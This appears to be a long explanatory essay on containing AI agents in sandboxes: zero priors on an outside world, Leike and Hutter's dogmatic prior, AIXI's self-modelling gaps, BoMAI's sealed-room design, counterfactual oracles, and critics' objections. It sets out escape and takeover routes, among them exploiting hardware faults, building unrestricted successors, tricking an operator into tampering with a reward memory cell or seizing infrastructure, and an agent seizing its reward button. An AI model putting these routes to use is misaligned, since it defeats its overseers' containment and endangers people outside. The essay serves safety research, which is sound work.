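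An agent can check its model by comparing the data it receives with the data the model would typically produce. Suppose the outside light in the brightness example is off for 50 readings and then shines at 2 units for the next 50. The average brightness is still about 3, but the variance of the readings is about 2 instead of the 1 the agent expected, a discrepancy of about seven standard errors. An agent that also had to learn the size of the noise would pass this check, because it would conclude that the noise was larger. It would need a different check, such as whether neighbouring readings resemble each other more than they would by chance.

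The original outside light added exactly 1 unit every time. No check on the readings could detect it, because the agent's model of the readings is correct. Heidhues and colleagues prove that once the beliefs of an agent like the dial agent have settled, the noise it infers from its results has exactly the distribution it expects. Comparing the two would therefore not reveal a problem, even with infinite data.

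The dial agent passes the test only because it keeps choosing almost the same action. At a setting of 5, it gets the 5 units it expects. If someone forced it to try 6, it would expect 4.2 units and get 5.8. Heidhues and colleagues show that their agent would fail if it had to keep taking two different actions, even if it did so more and more rarely.

The agent might also notice hypercompression. If its prior and hypotheses were right, the probability that its averaged forecasts would beat the true hypothesis by K or more units of log loss (using natural logarithms) would be at most e^−K. In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's runs, the average beat the best hypothesis by more than 30 units after about 90 observations. Under the learner's own assumptions, the probability of this was below e^−30, or about one in ten trillion.

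From a failed check, the agent learns that its theory is wrong but not how to fix it. If a light comes and goes, the agent could add to its theory either a lamp outside or a source inside with a daily cycle. The designer can restrict it to inside sources, and the agent will then pass its checks without ever believing in anything outside. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman considers his philosophy of checking and revising models underdeveloped, so that philosophy wouldn't give the designer a complete rule for revising the agent's theory.

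### A hypothesis that says "something else"

The agent could instead reserve some credence for explanations it hasn't thought of. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a "catch-all" hypothesis, which *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines as the claim that all the available theories are false. According to the same paper, we often accept a theory because we have eliminated its rivals, but this is justified only if we have no reason to expect that there are plausible theories nobody has thought of. An agent reasons this way if it rules out random noise and so becomes certain of a hidden process inside its sandbox, without allowing for other explanations it hasn't considered.

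Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all were true, but "something else" makes no definite predictions, so that probability has no obvious value. Dennis Lindley and the statistician George Barnard argued about this in a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2017), a post on the Error Statistics blog. Lindley was willing to give the other hypotheses some probability ε and calculate everything else assuming they were false. Barnard objected that the probabilities would then depend on an unspecified ε, and that one couldn't compare results from different experiments. A contribution in an earlier post, *G.A. Barnard* (2014), calls the "something else" hypothesis "quite workable", provided one can honestly believe that it is improbable.

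Lindley's approach gives the agent relative credences in its named theories, but it can't determine when the agent should stop trusting all of them. The designer would have to settle that by choosing predictions for the catch-all hypothesis, or by adding a rule that raises the agent's credence in the catch-all after a failed check.

A catch-all hypothesis can undo the exclusion if the agent may later move some of its credence to new hypotheses. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* describes Shimony's account, in which an agent begins with a limited set of seriously proposed hypotheses and adds new ones as they come up. Suppose the agent from the lamp example had given a credence of 0.01 to "something else" and later thought of the operator. If it moved a tenth of that 0.01 to the operator, a single lamp pattern would raise its credence in the operator to about 0.94, ignoring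 the credence left in the catch-all.

A designer could define the catch-all as "something else inside the sandbox" to prevent this. The agent could then admit that its theories had failed while remaining certain that the cause was inside. But something would have to determine whether each new theory the agent thought of described an outside world, which is the same problem the designer would face in deleting such theories from the original prior.

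## How would such a prior change what the agent does?

An agent that gives the outside world zero credence has no reason to test whether that world exists. It may still run the same tests to learn about its own universe, and its actions may affect the outside world even though it never believes there is one.

### The value of a test

A Bayesian agent has reason to give up reward for an experiment only if some possible result would lead it to a better plan. Suppose the agent can press a switch, which reduces its reward by 1 unit. A lamp then flashes if there is an operator and stays dark if there isn't. The agent can also send a request, which gains it 50 units if an operator receives the request and loses it 20 if nobody does.

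An agent with credence 0.1 in an operator won't send the request without testing first, because it would expect 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 20 = −13 units. If it presses the switch and sends the request only if the lamp flashes, it expects 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 units, so it runs the test. An agent with credence 0 is certain that the lamp will stay dark, so it would expect only to lose 1 unit by pressing the switch. If pressing the switch lost it nothing, pressing and not pressing would tie, and the agent might press it anyway.

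The same reasoning applies to any experiment whose only use is to test an excluded hypothesis. Any given result is equally probable under all the remaining hypotheses, so no result that the agent considers possible would change its credences or its plan.

But the equivalence argument applies to experiments too. Suppose the agent also has credence 0.1 in a hidden store of resources inside the sandbox, which would make the lamp flash and release 50 units in response to the same request. Pressing the switch is again worth 4 units, so the agent presses it. If the lamp flashes, the agent sends its request, and the operator receives it.

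An agent that is still learning the laws of its sandbox could have many reasons like this to run tests. It might want to know whether cells at the edge of the grid follow the same rules as cells in the middle, or whether very large patterns ever behave differently from small ones. These tests could also expose faults in the computer. The zero prior prevents them only if nothing the agent might learn about its own universe would make them worth running.

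### Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior

A prior can also make an agent keep to one policy without ruling out any environment. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how to construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy. The prior gives high weight to an environment that sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, as soon as it departs from the policy.

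Let π be any computable policy, ξ the average forecast under any universal prior, and ε any positive number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected future reward, scaled to the same range. By Theorem 7, there is another universal prior, with average forecast ξ′, such that the next action of π is the only optimal one under ξ′ whenever the agent has followed π so far and the value of π under ξ is above ε.

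The proof begins with an environment ν. While the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first departure, it produces a blank observation and a reward of 0 at every step. Leike and Hutter then mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict every observation equally well, so its observations never shift credence between them. Their normalized weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Following π has the same value under both, and that value is more than ε. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π.

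With ε at 0.01, the agent has a credence of about 0.99 that departing from π leads to hell. If π always pulls a lever with an average reward of 0.3 and a second lever would give 0.9, the agent expects at most 0.0099 from switching. It therefore never tries the second lever and never learns that it is safe.

Corollary 8 extends this to the agent's overall value. Because the agent discounts future rewards, those after some step k hardly affect this value. There are only finitely many possible histories up to step k, and a universal prior gives π some positive value after each of them. A designer can choose an ε smaller than all these values, so the agent follows π until step k. Its overall value then differs from that of π by as little as the designer wants, in every environment, computable or not. Corollary 9 shows that if the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy, even an uncomputable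 one, some universal prior makes it the only optimal policy until the end of that lifetime.

The agent may depart from π if it expects very little from following it. Suppose ε is still 0.01, the value of π has fallen to 0.005, and the best alternative is worth 0.8 under ξ. Departing then has an expected value of about 0.008, which is more than the agent expects from following π permanently. If it departs and receives any positive reward, that refutes ν, whose weight falls to 0, and the agent then behaves like an ordinary AIXI with the original prior. A designer relying on this construction would therefore have to keep rewarding the agent for following π, and a single hardware fault that changed one of the agent's actions might be enough to lead to ν being refuted.

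Leike and Hutter's prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, including those with operators. While the agent follows the policy, its forecasts are exactly those of an AIXI with the original prior, so it would learn to predict an operator's signals just as quickly. By contrast, a zero prior fixes what the agent can believe about the operator but leaves it free to explore. Leike and Hutter's construction is therefore closer to what a designer wants if the main goal is to control what the agent does.

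Such a prior also makes the agent perform badly. In one example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the prior makes it stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right. It averages one third per bit, while random guessing would average a half. Yet the agent is still optimal in the only sense that AIXI ever is. As *From AGI to ASI* explains, AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over environments, weighted by its own prior, not the highest reward in each environment.

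Leike and Hutter call such priors unnatural, but they have no definition of a natural one. One might require that programs for an ordinary universal computer need only a few extra bits to run on the computer that defines the prior. Their construction meets this requirement, because programs need at most 10 extra bits when ε is 0.001.

### Getting the agent to explore

Leike and Hutter blame the freeze on a lack of exploration, since an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it has learned much. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp addresses this by adding periods of deliberate exploration. With any universal prior, its average shortfall from the best possible value is guaranteed to shrink to zero over time. But BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also fall into a trap and still meet the guarantee, because once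 it can't escape, even a very bad outcome may be the best one available. Leike and Hutter also mention other options, such as agents that are optimistic about unfamiliar actions and agents that seek knowledge for its own sake.

The problem disappears in environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other, provided it looks far enough ahead. The Bayes-optimal policy then eventually performs as well as possible. No such environment contains a hell, so the threat can't be part of the prior.

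*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, restates the problem and names Thompson sampling as a remedy. An agent using Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example with ε at 0.01, it would pick ν about 99% of the time and follow π. The other 1% of the time, it would pick an ordinary environment and might try the second lever. The first reward from that lever would refute ν.

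Thompson sampling can't repair a zero prior, because the agent never picks a hypothesis with credence 0. Adding random actions wouldn't help either, because Bayes' rule would keep the agent's credence in an operator at 0 even if the agent stumbled on strong evidence for one.

### An agent that leaves itself out

AIXI's prior already excludes any world that contains AIXI. The prior covers only environments that a computer can simulate or at least approximate in a certain way, and AIXI's own calculations are too hard to simulate or approximate in that way. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is running their mind. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

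This exclusion wouldn't make AIXI safe to run. Its class leaves out the exact truth but still contains many close approximations, including worlds with people, computers and reward buttons, and AIXI can learn a great deal about them. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with a fictional defender of the agent, Bensinger (2014) expects AIXI to work out why humans press its reward button and then to try to seize the button and neutralise anyone in the way.

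Unlike AIXI, the agent that cousin_it proposed in *The Friendly AI Game* has a complete description of itself as a pattern in the grid, so its prior includes the agent but not the machine it runs on.

Researchers have tried several ways of including AIXI in the class of environments it considers. One uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, mainly because an ordinary program can approximate one such oracle, and therefore the agent, increasingly well the longer it runs. They think its main limitation is that it assumes unlimited computing power. Self-AIXI, another version of the agent, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment.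 Its original theory assumed that the agent's policy was among those it considered. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a class of policies for which this is true.

A more direct method treats the agent's actions and observations as a single sequence that the same rules might explain. Wyeth and Hutter call the result "joint AIXI" and show that it can fail to learn even a trivial environment in which the reward always copies the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. If an adversary picks the actions, it can choose a sequence that prevents joint AIXI from ever predicting the reward reliably. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. A standard adjustment, which makes the predicted probabilities sum to 1, lets it learn any deterministic environment.

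In the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy describes her theory of infra-Bayesianism as a way to analyse learning when one can't assume that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class.

### Can the agent foresee its own destruction?

Bensinger argues that an agent like AIXI can't understand that something might destroy it, such as an anvil falling on its hardware. AIXI's hypotheses are about what it will observe next, and it assumes that it will go on choosing actions by the same formula whatever happens. He says adding sensors that scan its own circuits wouldn't solve this, because the agent could predict the sensor readings perfectly without realising that damage to its memory chips would damage its memories.

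The defender in the dialogue suggests teaching the agent to avoid danger, for instance by punishing it when it approaches a cliff. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn only about the small punishments it had received. It might suspect a large reward at the bottom and jump to find out. It might also notice that a person's hands move towards a button just before each punishment, and test what happens when the hands are gone.

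The defender also suggests adding a special "death" observation. Bensinger objects that a program that predicts everything the agent has seen so far, followed by "death" forever, will always be more complex than some program that predicts more of the same. An agent that had never seen "death" would therefore consider it unlikely.

Two years later, Martin, Everitt and Hutter answered part of this argument in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They point out that the probabilities AIXI gives to its next observation may add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without producing any more output. They interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, so if the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent has a 0.1 chance of never observing anything again. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state it can't escape,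 where every reward is 0. The agent can therefore plan around death without having an explicit concept of it.

How the agent treats death depends on the range of rewards the designer chooses, because death always counts as a reward of 0. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is as bad as the worst possible life, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever something better is available. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, death becomes the best possible result, and the same agent will seek it. In most models of decision-making, subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change the agent's behavior.

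Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI becomes more confident of surviving the longer it survives, whatever the true risk. Suppose it starts with equal credence in a safe environment and one with a 10% chance of death at each step. After 20 steps, its credence in the dangerous environment falls to about 0.11, and its estimate of the chance of death at the next step falls from 5% to about 1%. If the environment really is dangerous, the agent is just among the 12% that survive 20 steps. It may still expect certain untried actions to be deadly.

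Some commenters on *The Problem with AIXI* also thought Bensinger had overstated the problem. One who had discussed it with Hutter said Hutter thought the anvil wouldn't matter in practice, because the agent would use its camera to watch its own body act and would form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces its actions. Another imagined AIXI discovering a computer whose outputs always matched its own. AIXI could test the connection by making a trivial change to that computer, which would do much less damage than dropping an anvil on it.

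These replies work only if the agent can form hypotheses about the hardware. An agent with a zero prior on the outside world can't form hypotheses about the computer that runs its sandbox. Suppose one plan earns 10 units per step, and a second earns 11 but has a 1% chance of crashing the computer at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the first plan earns 10,000 units and the second earns about 1,100 on average. An agent that rules out a crash expects 11,000 from the second plan, so it chooses that one. It can't correct this mistake from experience, because it observes nothing after the crash.

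The agent would regain some caution if its prior included a hypothesis on which the sandbox itself might end. It could then learn that large patterns are dangerous without believing in a computer, if it received some warning before a crash, such as a slight irregularity in the cells.

### Reaching outside without believing in it

One worry in the 2011 thread was that the agent might break out while exploiting odd laws of its own universe. In reply, cousin_it pointed to the prior, which gave no chance to "weird properties". If the prior contains only a single, fully specified universe, the agent won't plan to use a loophole that the prior rules out, although it might trigger one by accident. But an agent that learns its universe's laws might notice that flickering one pattern very quickly sometimes changes a distant cell, add this to its theory as a law, and use it. If the real cause is a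 weakness in the computer's memory, the agent has learned to manipulate the hardware while thinking only about cells.

An experiment in electronics shows that a system can come to use its surroundings without having any beliefs. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, combines and alters the best designs, searched for ways to connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. The experimenters tested each design on the real board. They wanted the circuit to oscillate at 25 kHz, but they also had to reward any strong output, because otherwise the search never got started.

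Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough to pass for oscillation during each 2-millisecond test. The search had started with no radio receiver and no information about the computers.

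Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. In earlier experiments, some had used the measuring instrument as part of the circuit and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

A prior on the outside world would have made no difference here, since the search had no prior. The radio circuits spread because they scored well, which they did because they were tested on physical hardware. Bird and Layzell argue that this could hardly happen in a simulation, where the experimenter has to specify in advance everything that can affect the circuit. When they simulated the evolved oscillators, including the stray electrical effects they expected, the circuits did not oscillate.

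This counts in favour of cousin_it's choice of a simulated universe. A pattern in the Game of Life can't pick up a radio signal unless the signal changes a cell, which would be a hardware fault. If the sandbox is a physical enclosure, the agent's surroundings can affect it in many ways the designer hasn't thought of. In that case, shielding the equipment or scoring designs in a simulation would give more protection than changing the agent's prior.

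### Agents that the agent builds

In the thread, wasistdas warned that the agent might build successors that lack its prior and could overthrow it. Whether the agent would build them depends on what it expects them to encounter.

The agent may well build successors that don't share its prior if a general-purpose learner is even slightly easier to build than one with the exclusion. It would regard any credence they give to an operator as a mistake, one that might lead them to waste resources, for example by giving up 1 unit to press the switch. But the mistake may look very small to the agent. Suppose a successor starts with credence 0.9 in its maker's hypotheses, in their original proportions, and 0.1 in various outside worlds. However long it runs, its total log loss can't exceed its maker's by more than log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits.

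The agent also can't take into account the danger that wasistdas described. It is certain that there is no outside world, so it gives probability 0 to its successors discovering one. It can still foresee that they will come to believe in one. If the lamp has been flashing patterns, the agent attributes them to a hidden process and expects more. It can calculate that a successor whose prior didn't rule out an outside world would soon be almost certain that there is an operator. The agent would regard this belief as a delusion, and if the delusion seemed likely to be harmful, it would have a reason to pass on its own prior. An agent that had seen no such signals would have much less reason to do so.

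Bensinger makes a related point about AIXI, which has a blind spot about being part of the world. He argues that if AIXI built computable agents to work in the world, it would soon learn not to give them this blind spot, because agents that had it would keep destroying themselves. He concludes that a self-improving system is unlikely to keep such a flaw. This argument applies to the zero prior only if the agent can notice that successors with some credence in an outside world do better, which requires a hypothesis on which they do. An agent with an inside partner for the operator hypothesis could learn that successors who talk to "the operator" earn more reward. It could then deliberately build such successors while believing that they were wrong about whom they were talking to.

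A designer might forbid the agent to build anything except exact copies of itself. But an agent that solves hard problems will probably run searches, and a search can produce a system that uses the outside world even though nobody intended it to, as the genetic algorithm did. The designer would have to restrict every program the agent writes, including programs nobody would think of as agents.

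## Can an agent be made to ignore the outside world without denying it?

An agent that believes in the outside world would still leave it alone if it had nothing to gain by changing anything there, so a designer may not need to make the agent disbelieve in it. In *The Friendly AI Game*, Alexandros doubted that the single-universe prior was needed, and later work gives some support to that doubt.

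*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the most developed example, an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The paper presents it as an idealised design that is far too slow to run. BoMAI's prior gives positive weight to the true environment, including everything outside the room where it operates, but favours hypotheses in which nothing it does to the outside world can affect the rewards it tries to maximise.

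### A sealed room and a short horizon

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. The operator can leave by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

BoMAI tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. Suppose it could persuade the operator to go out and seize a power station. The operator would have to open the door first, and by then the episode's rewards would be fixed, so BoMAI would gain no reward from the plan even if it knew exactly how to make it work. AIXI adds up rewards over a much longer future, so it could gain a great deal by taking control of whatever determines them.

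None of this requires the agent to hold a false belief. Cohen and colleagues remark that a sufficiently advanced agent in this room would infer that an outside world exists without observing it directly. Without an outside world, for example, it would be hard to explain how an operator could leave and come back with new information.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions. BoMAI hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over falls to 0, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proofs assume that the true environment is in BoMAI's hypothesis class, so a designer who removed every hypothesis containing an outside world would lose these guarantees.

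### Why the room is not enough

The computer stores BoMAI's rewards in its memory, which someone could alter after the episode. One hypothesis is that the reward is the number the operator types, and another is that it is the number a certain memory cell will hold a year later. The two numbers are the same unless someone tampers with the cell, so both hypotheses predict BoMAI's observations equally well.

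The best plan depends on which hypothesis is true, though. If the second is true, BoMAI should trick the operator into starting some process outside that will eventually set the cell to 1. BoMAI will see no evidence against this hypothesis unless someone tampers with the memory, so its choice between the two hypotheses depends on its prior.

### A prior that penalises memory

Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Between episodes, the machine can use an unlimited tape for its calculations, but it can't output any observations or rewards. During an episode it has to output them, and can use only a tape of ℓ cells to work them out. Its prior weight depends on its program and is also proportional to

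β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A smaller β penalises memory more heavily.

A machine for the typed-number hypothesis can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode, simulating only the room while the door is shut and computing what happened elsewhere after the episode ends. Its predictions are just as accurate, because nothing outside can affect the room until the door opens. Under the memory-cell hypothesis, each reward depends on events over the following year. A machine for this hypothesis apparently has to simulate those events during the episode, within the limited memory, so it has a lower prior weight.

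"Frozen" describes the order of the machine's calculations. The typed-number hypothesis can include a complete and accurate outside world, so BoMAI can accept the hypothesis without believing anything false.

BoMAI also acts only on the hypothesis that is most probable at the start of the episode, instead of averaging over all of them. A harmful hypothesis with a credence of 0.1 would have some influence on an agent that averaged, but it doesn't affect BoMAI unless it is the most probable one.

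### A discount instead of a zero

With β at 0.5, each extra memory cell halves a hypothesis's prior weight. If two hypotheses' programs count equally, the one that needs 40 more cells therefore starts about 10^12 times less likely. Forty bits of evidence in its favor would make the two equally likely, but under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence could raise a prior of zero.

If the operator smuggles in a phone and reads messages from outside while typing, a hypothesis that simulates the outside world during the episode might predict the operator better by one bit per episode. After about 40 episodes, it would catch up with hypotheses that leave the outside world out, and BoMAI would begin to learn that the messages were influencing the operator. But BoMAI would also lose its protection, since it could now use the phone to affect its rewards through the outside world. The design therefore depends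 on the room being sealed.

The memory-cell hypothesis gains no such evidence, because it makes the same predictions as its rival. It could still start out more likely if its program were simpler. Suppose it needs 40 more cells, but its simpler program gives it an advantage of 60 bits. With β at 0.5, each cell counts for one bit, so the memory penalty is 40 bits and the memory-cell hypothesis starts about a million times more likely than the typed-number hypothesis. With β at 0.25, each cell counts for two bits, so the penalty is 80 bits and the typed-number hypothesis starts about a million times more likely. The designer needs a β small enough that the memory penalty exceeds the advantage of the simpler program.

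### What makes a hypothesis benign?

Roughly, a hypothesis is benign if an episode's rewards don't depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode have affected. Cohen and colleagues point out that this isn't a proper definition, because a hypothesis is an abstract program, and events in the real world don't cause the numbers it outputs.

They deal with this by comparing those numbers with features of the real world. A feature is any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the world, such as the number the operator types. A hypothesis models a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, the rewards it predicts have the same probabilities as the feature has in reality. A hypothesis is benign if it models a feature that isn't caused by outside events that resulted from the episode's actions. The typed number is such a feature, but the contents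 of the memory cell a year later are not. A hypothesis whose rewards match no feature isn't benign either.

Cohen and colleagues leave open what "the state of the real world" is. They say that making the construction mathematically precise would be an enormous project, but that their proof only needs this to be possible in principle. The designer doesn't have to apply the definition to any program, so they don't have to recognise an outside world in code. The prior only counts memory cells, and a separate assumption connects the count to benignity.

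### The theorem

Let μ be a perfectly accurate hypothesis. By Lemma 1, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI's most probable hypothesis never uses more memory during an episode than μ does.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues group all the hypotheses that need more memory than μ. The group's average prediction has at most a 1/c chance of beating μ's by a factor of c or more infinitely often. So if μ starts with more than c times the group's total weight, the chance that members of the group keep returning to first place is below 1/c. The designer can make c as large as they like by lowering β, which reduces the group's weight relative to μ's.

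Cohen and colleagues don't give numbers for this, but an example shows how small β might have to be. Suppose the prior multiplies β^ℓ by a separate weight for the program, and that weight is 2^-100 for μ's program. Then the ratio of μ's weight to the group's is 2^-100 × (1 − β)/β.

| β | Evidence that cancels 40 extra cells | Upper limit on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-1 | 40 bits | No useful limit |
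| 2^-110 | 4,400 bits | 0.001 |
| 2^-120 | 4,800 bits | 0.000001 |

A mild discount thus gives no guarantee in this example, while a severe one makes BoMAI slow to learn. With β at 2^-110, an accurate hypothesis about the operator that needs a billion more cells than a crude one has to predict better by 110 billion bits in total before BoMAI will prefer it.

Lemma 1 is only about memory, so the safety result also needs the Space Requirements Assumption. Under this assumption, any non-benign hypothesis that predicts accurately enough what BoMAI will see under its own policy needs more memory than μ. The intuition is that simulating a room and part of the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone.

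BoMAI's leading hypothesis eventually becomes accurate and, with high probability, uses no more memory than μ. By the assumption, every such hypothesis is benign. So as β approaches 0, the probability that the leading hypothesis is benign in every episode after some point approaches 1, which is Theorem 5. For any particular β, the agent may still have some probability of failure, and the theorem sets no limit on how long the agent takes to reach that point.

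The evidence for the assumption is slight. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median, and used the width of its widest layer as a measure of memory. The widths were 8 to 24 for tasks whose state had two to four dimensions, and 400 and 1,600 for the two tasks with 24 dimensions. Because the widths for those two tasks differ fourfold, the difficulty of a task may matter as well as its size. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest a closer test, which would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

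### What the critics said

Cohen (2019) used an online forum to invite criticism of an earlier draft of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and paid prizes for the best comments. The prior in that draft penalised computing time, not memory.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, won $90 for finding a way around the penalty. The draft penalised the time a machine took to make its predictions, but not the time needed to produce the machine's description. With a few extra bits, the description could include a table of precomputed answers for a huge number of episodes. The time penalty would then have no effect for longer than anyone could run the agent. Cohen conceded the point and changed the prior.

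The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about simulated aliens. The shortest program that predicts the operator well might describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that someone was using their universe to make predictions, and predict accurately until BoMAI relied on them. They could then change their predictions to make BoMAI manipulate the operator and take over the outside world. One comment compares this to finding the shortest program that gets a stranded robot off a planet, which might be a general intelligence whose goal is to leave.

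Cohen replied that a program that simulates aliens running a prediction method must be slower than one that just runs the method, so the time penalty would favour the program without aliens. Wei Dai answered that the program with aliens might be much shorter, because the method could take many bits to write out. Christiano won another $35 for the related argument that the laws of physics may have a short description while a fast approximation to them has a long one, and that simulated scientists could work out the approximation from the laws.

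The published prior doesn't penalise slowness, so Cohen's reply no longer applies in the same form. Aliens could also do much of their thinking between episodes, when memory is unlimited. The Space Requirements Assumption rules them out only if their universe predicts accurately for the whole future and still isn't benign. A universe that predicts well for a million episodes and then misleads BoMAI will lose credence only after it has misled it. As a commenter noted, the theorem allows such hypotheses to cause trouble any finite number of times.

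Another comment went further, arguing that the agent might become harmless in the long run even without the special prior. A harmful hypothesis that leads BoMAI to act differently has to make a different prediction, so it loses credence if it is wrong, and this can happen only finitely often. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on the agent trying dangerous plans and learning from the results. He and his colleagues expect BoMAI to be safe much earlier than the theorem guarantees. Their informal argument is that it should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans outside.

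David Krueger, another prize-winner, questioned whether simulating the outside world is wasted effort. The operator thinks about the future when deciding what to type, so a program that predicts the operator may need to simulate some of that future. Cohen answered that the operator's thoughts would not cover everything a harmful hypothesis had to simulate. Krueger was objecting to the draft's time penalty, but his point also applies to the Space Requirements Assumption, because the operator's mind may already represent part of the outside world.

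Other critics accepted that BoMAI might have no plans for the outside world but doubted that it would be useful or harmless. Wei Dai imagined asking it whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because otherwise the operator will leave and its rewards will stop. Christiano objected that BoMAI would give answers that look good to a human rather than answers that are good. Wei Dai also worried that it might win high rewards by teaching the operator very persuasive but harmful ideas, which the operator would then spread outside. BoMAI would gain nothing from their spread, but they could still do great damage. Cohen thought such a disaster unlikely by accident, and suggested changing the set-up whenever an operator turned out to have been manipulated.

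Cousin_it also won a prize for asking how BoMAI would avoid running simulations that contain a lot of suffering. Cohen replied that it wouldn't unless someone added this feature.

One commenter asked whether the agent needs a sealed room at all, or only the belief that it is in one. The false belief would remove any reason to plan around effects outside the room, just as a zero prior would. But BoMAI's prior allows it to learn from leaks, so the designer would have to stop it from discovering that the room isn't sealed.

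### What the 2021 version changed

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, specify the prior completely. A machine can store information in its internal states as well as on its tape, so they count both. If a machine has S states, its memory is

Space = ℓ + log2(S)

and its prior weight is proportional to

β^Space / (S² × N_S)

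where N_S is the number of machines with S states. Doubling the number of states therefore carries the same memory penalty as adding a cell. They also prove that this prior has finite entropy, meaning that the agent starts with only a finite amount of uncertainty, which the results about learning require. The safety theorem still depends on the Space Requirements Assumption.

The 2021 version adds two variants intended to produce correct answers instead of convincing ones. In the first, two agents in the sealed room debate a yes-or-no question in front of the operator, which gives each a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Both lose if the door opens early.

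The second variant rewards BoMAI for improving the operator's forecasts. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and types how probable it is. A log later records whether the event happened. The agent could score well by arranging for events to match the forecasts, so Cohen and colleagues have it predict the log on the assumption that its actions can't influence it. That assumption may well be false, since an operator who follows BoMAI's advice can change what happens outside. The designers here rely on something like a zero prior, but only on the agent's influence on the log, not on the outside world.

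### Three other approaches

The simplest alternative is to give the agent a goal that concerns only the sandbox. This needs no false belief, but an agent that places no value on the outside world may still find it useful. *The Friendly AI Game* opened with the worry that such an agent would use everything else as raw material. An agent that wanted as many live cells as possible in a physical grid, for example, would have a reason to take over other computers to make the grid bigger. The designer could instead define the goal over an abstract grid, whose contents depend only on its rules and not on the hardware. Tampering with the computer would then not change the score, but the agent could still use more computers to search for better moves. A sandbox-only goal is therefore safe only if nothing outside can help the agent achieve it. BoMAI is designed to meet this condition, while cousin_it's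 prior would make the agent believe that it is met.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a random device hides 1% of the answers, and an automatic system later scores those against what happened. The operators read the other 99%, for which the reward is always 0. An ordinary oracle asked whether a bank will fail might answer 90% and start a panic that makes its forecast accurate. If the bank has a 5% chance of failing when nobody reads the forecast, the counterfactual oracle gets the highest expected reward by answering 5%. It can know that people will probably read its answer without changing what it says, because its reward in that case is 0 whatever it answers. The design assumes that the oracle can't predict which answers will be hidden,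 that hidden answers stay unread, and that a machine can score them. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats the hidden answers as randomly chosen training examples and argues that other safety problems remain. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the protection also depends on how the system represents the unread case internally and on whether several oracles interact.

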